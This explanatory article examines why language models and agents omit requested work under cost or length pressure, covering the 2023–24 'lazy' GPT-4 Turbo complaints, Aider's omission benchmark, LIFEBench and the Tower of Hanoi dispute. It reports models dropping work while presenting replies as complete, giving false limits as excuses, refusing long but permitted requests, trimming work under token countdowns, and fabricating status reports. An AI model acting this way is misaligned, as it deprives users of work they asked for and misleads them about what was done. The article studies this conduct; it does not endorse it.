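# Effort-saving shortcuts in language models and agents under cost or length pressure

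## What an effort-saving shortcut is and where the pressure comes from

A language model takes an effort-saving shortcut when it omits requested or needed work but presents the task as done, or as done as far as is reasonable. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also drive agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, reading files, searching the web and running code. Users of both complain that the work is less thorough than they asked for, and they tend to call it "lazy". The word is a fair description of their experience. Whether it also describes the cause can be tested without assuming that a model tires or dislikes work.

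Suppose a shop owner pastes forty product descriptions into a chat window and asks for all of them in a friendlier tone. She might get any of these replies:

- Forty new descriptions, each a little shorter than the original, with nothing important gone.
- Five new descriptions and a remark that the rest follow the same pattern.
- Thirty-odd new descriptions, the last of which breaks off in the middle of a sentence.
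- Forty new descriptions, all of them clumsy, because this model cannot write any better.

Only the reply with five descriptions is a shortcut, but she could easily make the same complaint about the broken-off reply or the clumsy one.

### Efficiency, truncation and inability

The forty concise ones save effort too, but they give the shop owner everything she asked for. It is harder to tell whether a model has taken a shortcut when it skips a check. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends asking a model to verify its answer before it finishes. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work unprompted and wastes tokens and time if the prompt demands checking as well. Some checks are therefore redundant, and dropping them is efficient. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, likewise reports that many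 applications can spend less without performing worse. But nobody knows beforehand which checks will find nothing, so the task may have needed a check even if skipping it turned out to be harmless.

The reply that breaks off mid-sentence has a mechanical cause. Each response Claude returns to a developer's program includes a field stating why the text ended, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible values. One value marks a response that the model ended itself. Others mark a response that reached the developer's output limit, filled the space the model can work in, or met a refusal. A developer can therefore use this field to tell the five-description reply from the cut-off one. The shop owner normally sees only the text and has to judge by the broken sentence. Under Anthropic's *Session budgets*, an operator may also set a dollar limit on an agent's session, and the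 platform pauses the session when spending reaches that limit.

If the clumsy forty are the best the model can manage, it has dropped nothing. We can test this by changing the conditions and seeing whether the quality rises. In *Effort*, Anthropic tells developers who see shallow reasoning from Claude Opus 4.7 on complex problems to raise the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons and works before it answers. If that fixes the problem, the model already had the ability to reason more deeply.

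A model that can write any five of the descriptions well may still be unable to write forty well in one reply. Accuracy and recall fall as text accumulates, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot". So even if the shop owner gets the missing thirty-five by asking for them in batches, she can't be sure that the model could have written all forty in one reply.

Whether an omission counts as a shortcut also depends on how the model presents it. If the reply had read "Here are five; thirty-five are still to do", it would be openly labelled incomplete work rather than a shortcut, though the other thirty-five descriptions would still be unwritten. The remark about the pattern instead makes the gap look like a sensible place to stop. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* contains a sample instruction that makes a similar distinction. It directs the model to finish every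 part that it can, to state exactly what it left out and why, and to remember that "scaling it down is the user's call, not yours." The same guide treats needless requests for permission as a fault in unattended work, because the user has already asked for the job and is not there to answer.

### Tokens, windows and the price of length

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. It writes them one at a time, so a longer reply takes longer to arrive. It also costs more. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If each new product description takes 200 tokens, forty of them cost 32 cents to write and five cost 4 cents. The 28-cent difference is negligible for a shop owner, but it adds up to $280,000 for a company that handles a million such requests.

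Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought and Anthropic's documents call thinking. Anthropic bills this text at the output rate, so 4,000 tokens of reasoning about tone would add another 16 cents to the shop owner's request. On hard tasks, the wait matters as much as the money. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns developers that a single request can take many minutes at higher effort, and an autonomous run can take hours.

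Two limits apply to all this text. The context window is the maximum amount a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and the reply in progress with its reasoning. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, and the others have 200,000. The output cap is a separate, much lower limit on what the model can generate in one response. It can be as high as 128,000 tokens on the models with the larger window, but developers often set it far lower.

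A token cap can start cutting replies short even though the model's behaviour has not changed. Claude Sonnet 5 divides text into tokens differently from its predecessor and, according to Anthropic, produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text. If a developer had set a cap of 10,000 tokens for the forty descriptions when they needed 8,000, they would now need 10,400. The reply would break off in the thirty-ninth description, and the shop owner would think the model had got worse at finishing.

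Agents accumulate text much faster than chats do. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and memory. When the model writes a request to use a tool, such as running a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the model for the next step. Because each step resends all the earlier ones, total input grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 4,000 tokens, then over fifty steps the harness resends 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) tokens, or 4.9 million. This costs about $39 at Fable 5.2's full input price, and about $1 at the price for cached text, which the provider has stored from the previous step and doesn't have to process again. Operators therefore have good reason to care how many steps an agent takes and how well the cache works.

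### Where the pressure enters

Pressure to do less can reach a model by way of its training, through settings and instructions that an operator chooses, or from the model's own estimate of how much room it has left. (An operator here is whoever builds a product on the model and configures it.)

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Designers can deliberately reward brevity with a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer responses. They can also reward it by accident. If a grader read only the first screenful of each reply to the shop owner, five good descriptions and a confident closing remark would score as well as all forty descriptions, so training would not favor writing all forty. The model could learn to stop early, even in later conversations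 where nobody has asked it to be brief.

Operators' choices are easier to observe, since developers can read about them and vary them. Claude's effort setting has five levels and affects the whole response, including tool use. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the level affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Anthropic says that at the lowest level, Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for fast, high-volume work, becomes more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check when given long agent prompts. For Opus 4.7 at low effort, it recommends explicit checklists for tasks with several sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a related verbosity setting, which defaults to medium, and OpenAI suggests low where developers want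 concise replies.

Default effort settings also matter, because many developers never change them. Earlier Opus models run at high effort by default, while Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium. A developer who changes only the model's name in a program therefore also lowers the effort level, perhaps without knowing it. Users of the finished product usually can't see the setting. An operator may have knowingly chosen to pay less for less checking, while the user reads a confident answer and assumes it was checked. If the reply doesn't mention the missing check, it is a shortcut from the user's point of view, even if the operator agreed to it.

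The least familiar of these pressures is the model's own estimate of how much room it has left. Some harnesses show the model a running count of its remaining tokens. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Fable 5 can occasionally suggest starting a new session, offer to summarise and hand over, or trim its own work in very long sessions, most commonly when it can see such a countdown. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where possible, or otherwise to tell the model that it has plenty of room. The guide is good evidence that this behaviour occurs, but it doesn't establish how often, because it calls such cases rare without giving frequencies.

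Yet Anthropic also offers a countdown as a feature. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer gives the model an advisory number of tokens for a whole task, at least 20,000, and the model sees how many remain as it works. The countdown is meant to change how much work the model does, so that it sets priorities and finishes with a proper summary, whereas a hard cap would stop it in the middle of an action. This effect is welcome if the limit is real. If an operator will pay for only 64,000 tokens, the operator wants the model to wrap up by 60,000. But many harnesses compress the earlier conversation into a summary when the context window fills, and then continue. A model that wraps up early in such a harness drops work because of a limit that would not have stopped it. Anthropic therefore suggests that developers tell the model about the compression, since Claude may otherwise wrap up its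 work as the limit approaches.

Outsiders cannot always tell what count of its remaining context, if any, a model receives. Anthropic's guide to context windows lists only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as models that receive automatic updates on their remaining context, but its guide to prompting adds Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. When Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5 finishes early, an outsider cannot be sure whether it was working from an accurate count or a guess.

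These pressures can also combine. For example, an operator's harness displays a countdown, the model bases its estimate of the remaining budget on it, and training has presumably shaped what the model does when the number gets low.

### What to ask of a case

Five questions sort most of this out:

1. What limit applied, and was it real? It may have been a hard cap, a request for brevity, a low effort setting or a mistaken estimate.
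2. What work went missing? Thirty-five product descriptions are easy to count. A search or a test that never ran leaves no gap in the text.
3. Could the model have done the work under the same conditions?
4. Did it disclose the omission? Fable 5's reports on its own progress were at one time unreliable enough for Anthropic to test a remedy. An instruction to check each claim against an actual tool result "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", the company says, even on tasks designed to provoke them.
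5. What changed the behaviour? More room, a different setting, a reworded prompt and a retrained model each point to a different cause.

One example is Fable 5 trimming its work under a countdown. The limit was often not pressing, since Anthropic suggests assuring the model that it has ample room, which would otherwise be false. Anthropic doesn't specify what the model trimmed, but the model could probably have done that work, because the company expects a reassuring sentence to keep it going. When the model offers to hand over to a new session, it discloses that work is unfinished, but when it trims, it may or may not. Hiding the countdown affects the behaviour, which is the most informative of the five answers because it ties the omission to something specific that a developer can remove.

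The last question matters so much because the output alone cannot show why the model produced it. Any of several causes could have led to the same five descriptions and remark about the pattern. Training may have favoured short replies, or the operator may have set effort to low or asked for brevity in instructions that the shop owner never sees. The model may have treated her message as a request for samples, or it may have continued in the manner of much human writing, in which an author gives a few examples and leaves the rest to the reader. Length might come up in the chain of thought, which would be a clue, but the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines the answer.

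The explanation that a model "was saving effort" is therefore best treated as a testable hypothesis. If it is right, omissions should become more common as the score penalty for length grows or the remaining room shrinks, and less common when those pressures are removed. Even a clear result would show only what the behaviour depends on, not that the model dislikes working.

Some responses look like effort-saving shortcuts but have other causes. Anthropic describes cases in which Claude ends its turn with an empty response of two or three tokens just after receiving a tool's result. One common cause is that the developer's program adds a line of text after every tool result. The conversation then shows the user speaking after each result, and the model ends its turn to fit that pattern. Anthropic recommends sending the tool results without the extra line.

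## GPT-4 Turbo and the "lazy ChatGPT" complaints of 2023–24

In late November 2023, many ChatGPT users began to complain that the chatbot had become lazy. About three weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of its best model. *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked for roughly fifty lines of code and got a few examples, which the chatbot said he could use as a template. A Reddit user who wanted a data file listing many products got a single row. According to Jeffrey, in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, the chatbot replied that the full job "would be quite lengthy", so the user could fill in the rest himself.

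Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* describes two more cases. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the game Pong and got placeholders and to-do notes where there should have been code. He told the model to stop leaving them, but it continued. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, compared his sessions from July with new ones and found that GPT-4 could still work out how to fix his code, but now explained the fix instead of making it.

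These replies fit the definition of a shortcut fairly well. The gaps were visible, but the model usually presented its stopping point as a sensible one. Lack of ability doesn't generally explain the gaps, since Matsakis found that rewording the request sometimes got the work done. These cases don't show how often the problem occurred, because annoyed users posted their failures and few people post about a request that went fine. Matsakis could not tell how widespread it was either.

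### OpenAI's replies

By 1 December, two OpenAI employees had publicly blamed at least some of the trouble on a known software bug, according to Matsakis. On 8 December, the company's ChatGPT account on X responded to the complaints, saying that OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix (OpenAI, 2023). The account said it did not mean that the model had changed itself, but that responses to only some prompts might have got worse, and that staff and customers could take a long time to notice, as Search Engine Roundtable recorded. In another post, the account wrote that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process" and that two runs on the same data can produce models that differ in personality, writing style and readiness to refuse, CIO Dive reported.

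OpenAI said only that it had not updated the model since 11 November, which some readers took to mean that nothing had changed. If the 11 November version already tended to leave work out, users might well have taken a couple of weeks to notice, and the complaints would have come roughly when they did.

OpenAI was also talking only about the model, but ChatGPT's replies depend on hidden instructions and serving software as well. Mollick pointed out that the mobile app used a different style of prompt, which made answers shorter. In another discussion of declining quality, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick said that the models in its API, which developers' programs use to reach them, were static. The software developer Simon Willison, in *The API does not just change without us telling you*, noted that this left out ChatGPT, which he suspected was updated far more often. Even a frozen model's performance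 may vary over time. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, report such variation in a later OpenAI model under a fixed prompt.

### The winter break hypothesis

One reply to the ChatGPT account's post asked whether a language model that imitates people and knows the date might be less useful in winter. This became known as the winter break hypothesis. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested to CIO Dive that the training text from December might be less detailed than the text from May. If so, a model that reads "December" in its instructions would write in less detail too.

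Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested the idea and posted his results on 11 December, which Willison (2023) quoted. He repeatedly asked GPT-4 Turbo, through the API, to program a machine-learning task without ready-made libraries. He changed only the month given in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that precede the user's message, setting it to either May or December. He collected 477 replies for each month and, according to Jeffrey, counted their characters. The May replies averaged 4,298 characters and the December replies 4,086, about 5% fewer. A t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that if the month made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up less than once in four million tries.

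Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of the replies don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. He found no difference using a test suited to such data, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023). His objection is weaker than it sounds, because a t-test compares averages, and the average of 477 replies comes close to following a bell curve even when individual lengths don't, unless a few replies are enormous. The usual alternative compares the replies' ranks by length rather than their averages. A handful of very long replies in May could therefore raise that month's average enough for a t-test to show a gap, while barely changing the ranking.

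SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* describes Arawjo as unable to reproduce Lynch's result. That would matter more than the choice of test, but how much it matters depends on how many replies he collected, which van der Watt does not give. Lynch's figures imply that single replies had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, three times the 212-character gap between the months. With 80 replies per month, a real gap of that size would pass the usual 5% threshold only about 56% of the time, so failing to find it would be weak evidence against it. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 190 replies per month. Jeffrey writes that someone reproduced the result independently but names nobody, while CIO Dive mentions users who had trouble reproducing it.

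Lynch's sample was large enough to detect the gap he found, but all 954 replies answered the same request, so the result may not hold for others. He also compared only two dates, which isn't enough to show a seasonal pattern. The model may just write a little more after the word "May" than after the word "December". His post doesn't mention whether he alternated between the two prompts. If he ran one month's batch first and the other later, the kind of variation over the day that Tschisgale and Wulff report could have produced a gap even if the date in the prompt had no effect.

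The stated date might slightly affect the length of a reply, but it is a poor explanation of the complaints. A reply can be 5% shorter without leaving anything out, whereas Wensing asked for fifty lines and got a few examples. Arawjo thought the difference too small for users to notice. *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the problem did not immediately end in January, after the holidays, and that OpenAI denied the seasonal explanation.

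### Aider's count of missing code

Lynch measured length, but users were complaining about missing work. The developer of Aider, an open-source tool that passes a programmer's files to a language model and applies the edits it returns, built a more direct measure, a benchmark for omitted code, and published the results in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

The benchmark has 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. In each, the model has to take a long method, a block of code that belongs to a larger unit called a class, and turn it into a stand-alone function outside the class. An automatic check then compares the number of grammatical elements in the new function with the number in the original. If the model has replaced the code with a comment such as "include original method body", the new function has far too few. Because the task is essentially cut and paste,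 a missing body is hard to attribute to a lack of programming skill.

The November version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks when it wrote edits in Aider's existing format, which gives a passage to search for and its replacement. With only the format changed to unified diffs, a notation programming tools commonly use to list removed and added lines, the same model passed 61% of the same tasks. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, which is the "3X" in the title.

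The rise from 20% to 61% overstates the change in laziness. It amounts to about 36 tasks, but the number of tasks with lazy comments fell by only eight. Most of the gain came from something else, perhaps fewer edits that Aider could not apply or fewer omissions that were not marked by a comment. Aider's developer calls the check a basic sanity test rather than a rigorous one.

The scores also do not show a collapse in November. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 26% with the old format and 59% with unified diffs, even though 28% of the files were too large for its context window. On the files that fit, its score with unified diffs was about 82%. The older model may therefore have been more thorough than the newer one, as users claimed, but smaller files are probably also easier.

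Aider's developer also tried some of the remedies people were sharing at the time. One user had replied to OpenAI's post that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" fixed the problem. The developer tested a similar prompt, which said that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared truncated code. It lowered the scores in both formats.

The large effect of the format is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was saving effort. Aider's instructions for unified diffs ask for whole rewritten blocks of code rather than minimal changes to single lines, so the better results did not come from asking for as little text as possible. The developer suspects that a diff resembles text for a program to read, and a program cannot act on the kind of hint people often leave each other, such as "add logic here". The benchmark doesn't test this explanation directly, but the result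 shows that an omission can depend on the kind of document the model is writing as well as on its length. Later researchers studied length more directly by asking models for very long answers.

### The fix and its mixed results

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a fix in a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo. In *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), OpenAI said the preview completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", but it gave no test results and did not identify a cause. The fix applied only to GPT-4 Turbo, and TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* warned that people using other models might still notice problems. On 4 February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the model should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

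Aider's developer had meanwhile run the benchmark on the new model. The results in *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* were more mixed than the title suggests. The January model did worse than the November model with unified diffs but better with the search-and-replace format. ChatGPT users don't normally ask for either format, so Altman could still have been right about what they would see.

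In April, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which could also take images as input. It scored 62% on Aider's older set of 133 small programming exercises, where other GPT-4 models had scored 63–66%. On the laziness benchmark it scored 34%, the worst of all the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin", according to Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024). It wrote short programs almost as well as earlier models but was much worse at copying long stretches of code. If OpenAI had found the cause of the laziness by January, its fix apparently did not carry over to this release.

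### What the public record can exclude

OpenAI never published a cause for the laziness, although it did so for other faults. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the gibberish ChatGPT produced on 20 February 2024 to a bug in the step where the model chooses its next token. In 2025, OpenAI explained at length why an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree). Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) compared that account to a good postmortem of an outage. Anthropic did publish causes for the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026.

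Many users suspected that OpenAI was cutting costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and in mid-November OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its capacity. Every omitted line saved OpenAI money, since subscribers paid a flat $20 a month. The incentive was less clear in the API, where developers paid by the token and shorter replies also brought in less revenue. Aider found omissions there too. Matsakis saw no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and OpenAI denied having one.

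That denial leaves open the possibility that cost-cutting made the model less thorough by accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentions the hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo further to cut costs, by training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one. No public evidence confirms this hypothesis or rules it out.

Over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones, might explain some of the flat refusals that users reported, but it does not explain the placeholders. Will Depue of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had a problem with over-refusal, but he listed "a recent laziness issue" separately. The reported cases support that distinction. Pong is not a sensitive subject, and the model did write Dobos's program, though it left parts out.

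Aider's benchmark detected the missing code, and OpenAI considered the problem real enough to fix. Users' rising expectations and the spread of the word "lazy" cannot explain those omissions, though they could well explain some of the volume of complaints. During an earlier wave of complaints, Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, had suggested that heavy users may perceive a decline where there is none. Whether the omissions had become more common by November is much less certain. The evidence for that is Mollick's comparison, which he called anecdotal, and Aider's rough comparison with the June model.

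A side effect of training is the explanation that best fits what OpenAI disclosed. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that fine-tuning, the later and cheaper stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, can change a model's behaviour while leaving its capabilities largely the same. Users described this kind of change, saying the model could do the work but didn't.

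It is unclear why the model's answers became less complete rather than more. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the company tends to train on one message at a time, and that a short reply then looks less complete than one that covers every possibility. This should favour long answers, so something else would have had to outweigh it, such as a penalty for length or raters who accepted a template. OpenAI has disclosed neither. Its remark that training runs differ does not explain the change, because it would fit almost any change in behaviour, including a shift towards more complete answers.

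## Tests that ask models for very long answers

When a user asks for an 8,000-word story and gets 1,200 words, the model may have stopped early even though it could have continued under the same conditions, or it may have been unable to write the full story without losing track of the plot, making mistakes or misjudging the length. Complaints like those about GPT-4 Turbo can't show which happened, but researchers can learn more by sending many requests that vary in length and wording.

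### Requests for up to 8,192 words

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models keep to a requested length. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, included 120 questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. The benchmark combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and set each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, making 10,800 requests in total.

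When a prompt asks for an exact length, the score depends on the relative deviation d, which is the written length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. A text that is too short scores 100 × e^(5d), so a text 10% short scores 61 and a text of half the requested length scores 8. The penalty for writing too much is milder, since a user can delete the excess.

Most models did reasonably well up to about a thousand words and then got much worse. GPT-4o missed an exact target of 1,024 words by 12% on average, but it missed a target of 8,192 words by 86%, typically writing only about 1,150 words when asked for the longer length. No model scored 40 or higher at 8,192 words. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average over all lengths, 75.4, and only two others averaged at least 60. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current performance.

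Some of the shortfall came from replies in which the model objected to the length. Zhang and colleagues call these "lazy generation strategies" and distinguish two kinds. In a direct refusal, the model declines the request and writes almost nothing, while in a refusal with attempt, it calls the length impractical but still supplies an outline, a summary or the opening of the text. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "platform limitations", and classed a matching reply as a direct refusal if it was under 100 words and as a refusal with attempt otherwise.

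Such replies were negligible at requested lengths of up to 1,024 words and rare at 2,048. At 4,096 words, they made up less than 5% of replies for most models. At 8,192 words, the average passed 10%, and o3-mini and its predecessor o1-mini came close to 50%. Most of o3-mini's were direct refusals, while o1-mini usually wrote something. Meta's Llama models gave such replies least often.

The keyword search misses every reply that ends early without an excuse. It could also mistake some finished stories for refusals with attempt, because it looks for "I'm sorry", which a character in a long story may well say. Finished stories are too long to be mistaken for direct refusals.

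A reply that admits it is incomplete is still a shortcut if its stated reason is false, because an invented limit makes the short version seem like the most anyone could expect. GPT-4o, for example, declined to write one script, saying that 8,192 words went "beyond the practical scope of this platform". Such an objection was probably correct for the models with the smallest output caps, because 8,192 English words take more than 8,192 tokens.

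### Able to write more, or not

Two LIFEBench results, taken together, are the best evidence that a model declined work it could do. When asked for *exactly* 8,192 words, o3-mini missed the target by 66% on average. When asked for *at least* 8,192 words on the same tasks, it fell short by only 12% on average, so it could evidently write that much in one reply. A direct refusal leaves nearly all of the text missing, so at most about one in eight of the replies to the "at least" requests could have been direct refusals.

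Yet saving effort does not explain o3-mini's refusals well. "At least 8,192 words" requires no less text than "exactly 8,192 words", so a model avoiding long answers should have refused both. Models count their own words badly, and o3-mini may have learned to refuse exact targets that it couldn't reliably meet. This is only a partial explanation, because it seldom refused when the target was exactly 4,096 words.

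The same comparison shows no sign of hidden ability in o1-mini, which fell 78% short even when asked for at least 8,192 words. GPT-4o fell 83% short, as did DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one with a long chain of thought) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With the "at least" wording, 12 of the 26 models fell short by more than half on average. Most models refuse far too rarely to explain these shortfalls, so most of the missing text must come from replies that ended early.

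A model may stop early because it has misjudged how much it has written. In a separate experiment, the researchers had each model add a word count to the end of its text. On long requests, the models tended to write too little and report more words than they had written. If a model stops at 3,000 words because it has miscounted them as 8,000, it has made an error rather than refused to write more. But the reported count may not be what makes a model stop. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small Chinese model, mostly repeated the number in the request, regardless of how much it had written.

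The researchers also measured the probability that a model assigns, at each step, to the special marker that ends its reply. In several open models, this probability fell as the requested length rose, but only up to about 2,048 words. Beyond that, the relationship broke down and often reversed. The length instruction therefore affects when a model stops, but the effect becomes unreliable well below the output cap.

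Reasoning models can check a draft before they answer, but counting its words takes a lot of text. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 5,900 words of reasoning as it drafted, counted and redrafted a story with a target of 1,024 words. At that ratio, a story of 8,192 words would need about 47,000 words of reasoning, or some 63,000 tokens, which is nearly all of the 65,536 tokens that the test allowed for reasoning and answer together.

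Giving models a plan helped far more. For 8,192-word creative tasks, the researchers wrote outlines resembling a book's table of contents and had four models work from them. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 1.7 to 71.9, and DeepSeek-V3's from 6.1 to 76.4. The models clearly had enough command of language to write at that length. But an outline changes the task by dividing it into shorter parts, so the improvement fits the explanation that the models couldn't plan or keep track of a long text at least as well as the explanation that they were reluctant to write one.

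Safety training can't be the only cause of the refusals, though Zhang and colleagues suspected that they were a form of over-refusal it had produced. They also tested four base models, which have had no safety training, by giving them examples to imitate. When asked for 8,192 words, all four sometimes refused, from about 5% of replies for Mistral-7B to 21% for GLM-4-9B. Another possible cause is the prevalence of short texts in the training data.

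### Missing parts in ordinary answers

Few users ask for answers as long as 8,000 words. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem in answers of a few hundred to a thousand words. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model three prompts: a question about quantum mechanics with five listed topics, a request for eight to ten challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a request for an essay of a stated length, such as 1,000 words.

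Each model answered every prompt in two modes. In the mode called "greedy", the model always takes its most probable next token. In the "detailed" mode, an additional instruction told it to be as exhaustive and lengthy as possible, and the researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that lets less probable tokens through. They called an answer lazy if the greedy version was significantly shorter than requested and missed at least one explicit requirement. By that standard, every combination they tested was lazy. These are the results they list:

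| Model and prompt | Words, greedy | Words, detailed | Expected content in greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | 70% |
| GPT-4o, list of challenges | 299 | 269 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | 40% |
| DeepSeek, quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | 30% |
| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 20% |

GPT-4o gave five challenges where the prompt asked for at least eight, and neither model mentioned Bell's inequalities, one of the listed quantum mechanics topics. These omissions are clear, but the test's measures are less precise. The criterion doesn't define "significantly shorter" with a number, and the list and the quantum question had no stated word count to compare against. The content score mainly checks for keywords, which may be why a list missing three items got 90%.

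Ma and Liu conclude that the models can write long texts "but they choose not to unless strongly prompted". The essay results support the claim about ability, at least for GPT-4o, which wrote 988 words in detailed mode and 326 in the other mode. DeepSeek's model also wrote far more in detailed mode, but still well under a thousand words.

The experiment can't show that models write short answers by choice. The two modes differ in both instruction and temperature, so either could have lengthened the essay. Each setting also has only one word count, which doesn't show how much length varies between runs. In the list task, GPT-4o wrote slightly less when told to be exhaustive, which would be odd if it only needed a stronger prompt to write more.

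LIFEBench gives another reason to doubt that the essay was typical. With a similar target of 1,024 words, GPT-4o missed the target by 12% on average over hundreds of tasks, whereas this essay fell 67% short. The model version, temperature or topic could explain the difference, but one essay is weak evidence of a general tendency.

A model can also miss many requirements without preferring short answers. If it meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Ma and Liu cite research by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed ten instructions at once only about 15% of the time. To distinguish forgetting from a preference for brevity, a researcher could ask for eight one-line items and then for eight long paragraphs. A model that was trying to write less should omit more paragraphs than lines, while a model that was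 losing track of the list should omit about as many of each.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers began to argue about the same distinction in puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens.

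Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and eventually reached zero. The models' reasoning at first got longer as the puzzles grew, but it began to shrink near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models still had most of their tokens left. The drop in reasoning length was largest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale. It also looks like the models gave up on the harder puzzles, which would be an effort-saving shortcut.

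Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that the models were only shortening their answers. His evidence was an output from a replication, posted by an X user. After listing some of the moves, the model wrote that the pattern continues, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If the task was to list every move, stopping there was a shortcut in the full sense. But one output doesn't show how often this happened in Apple's experiment.

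Lawsen also argued that the answers to some of the puzzles were too long for the token limit. To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move.

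| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Whole lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

The cap makes success impossible with 13 or more disks. Apple's prompt also told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that did this would have to write the list twice, which wouldn't fit under the cap even with 12 disks. But the cap can't explain the collapse in Apple's results, which began at seven or eight disks, because a model could write the whole eight-disk list 25 times within it.

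Lawsen's first version seemed to explain the failures by assuming that the models rewrote the list of moves so far at every move, which would have limited them to six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this on large puzzles, and Lawsen withdrew the assumption. He now accepts that most models fail well before they reach the output limit, and suggests that they misestimate how much they can write and stop too soon.

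Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper, from which they removed the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. Their strongest argument is that the models went wrong early in the list. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. Some replies may still have been abbreviated, but a model that only cut the list short would have written correct moves until it stopped.

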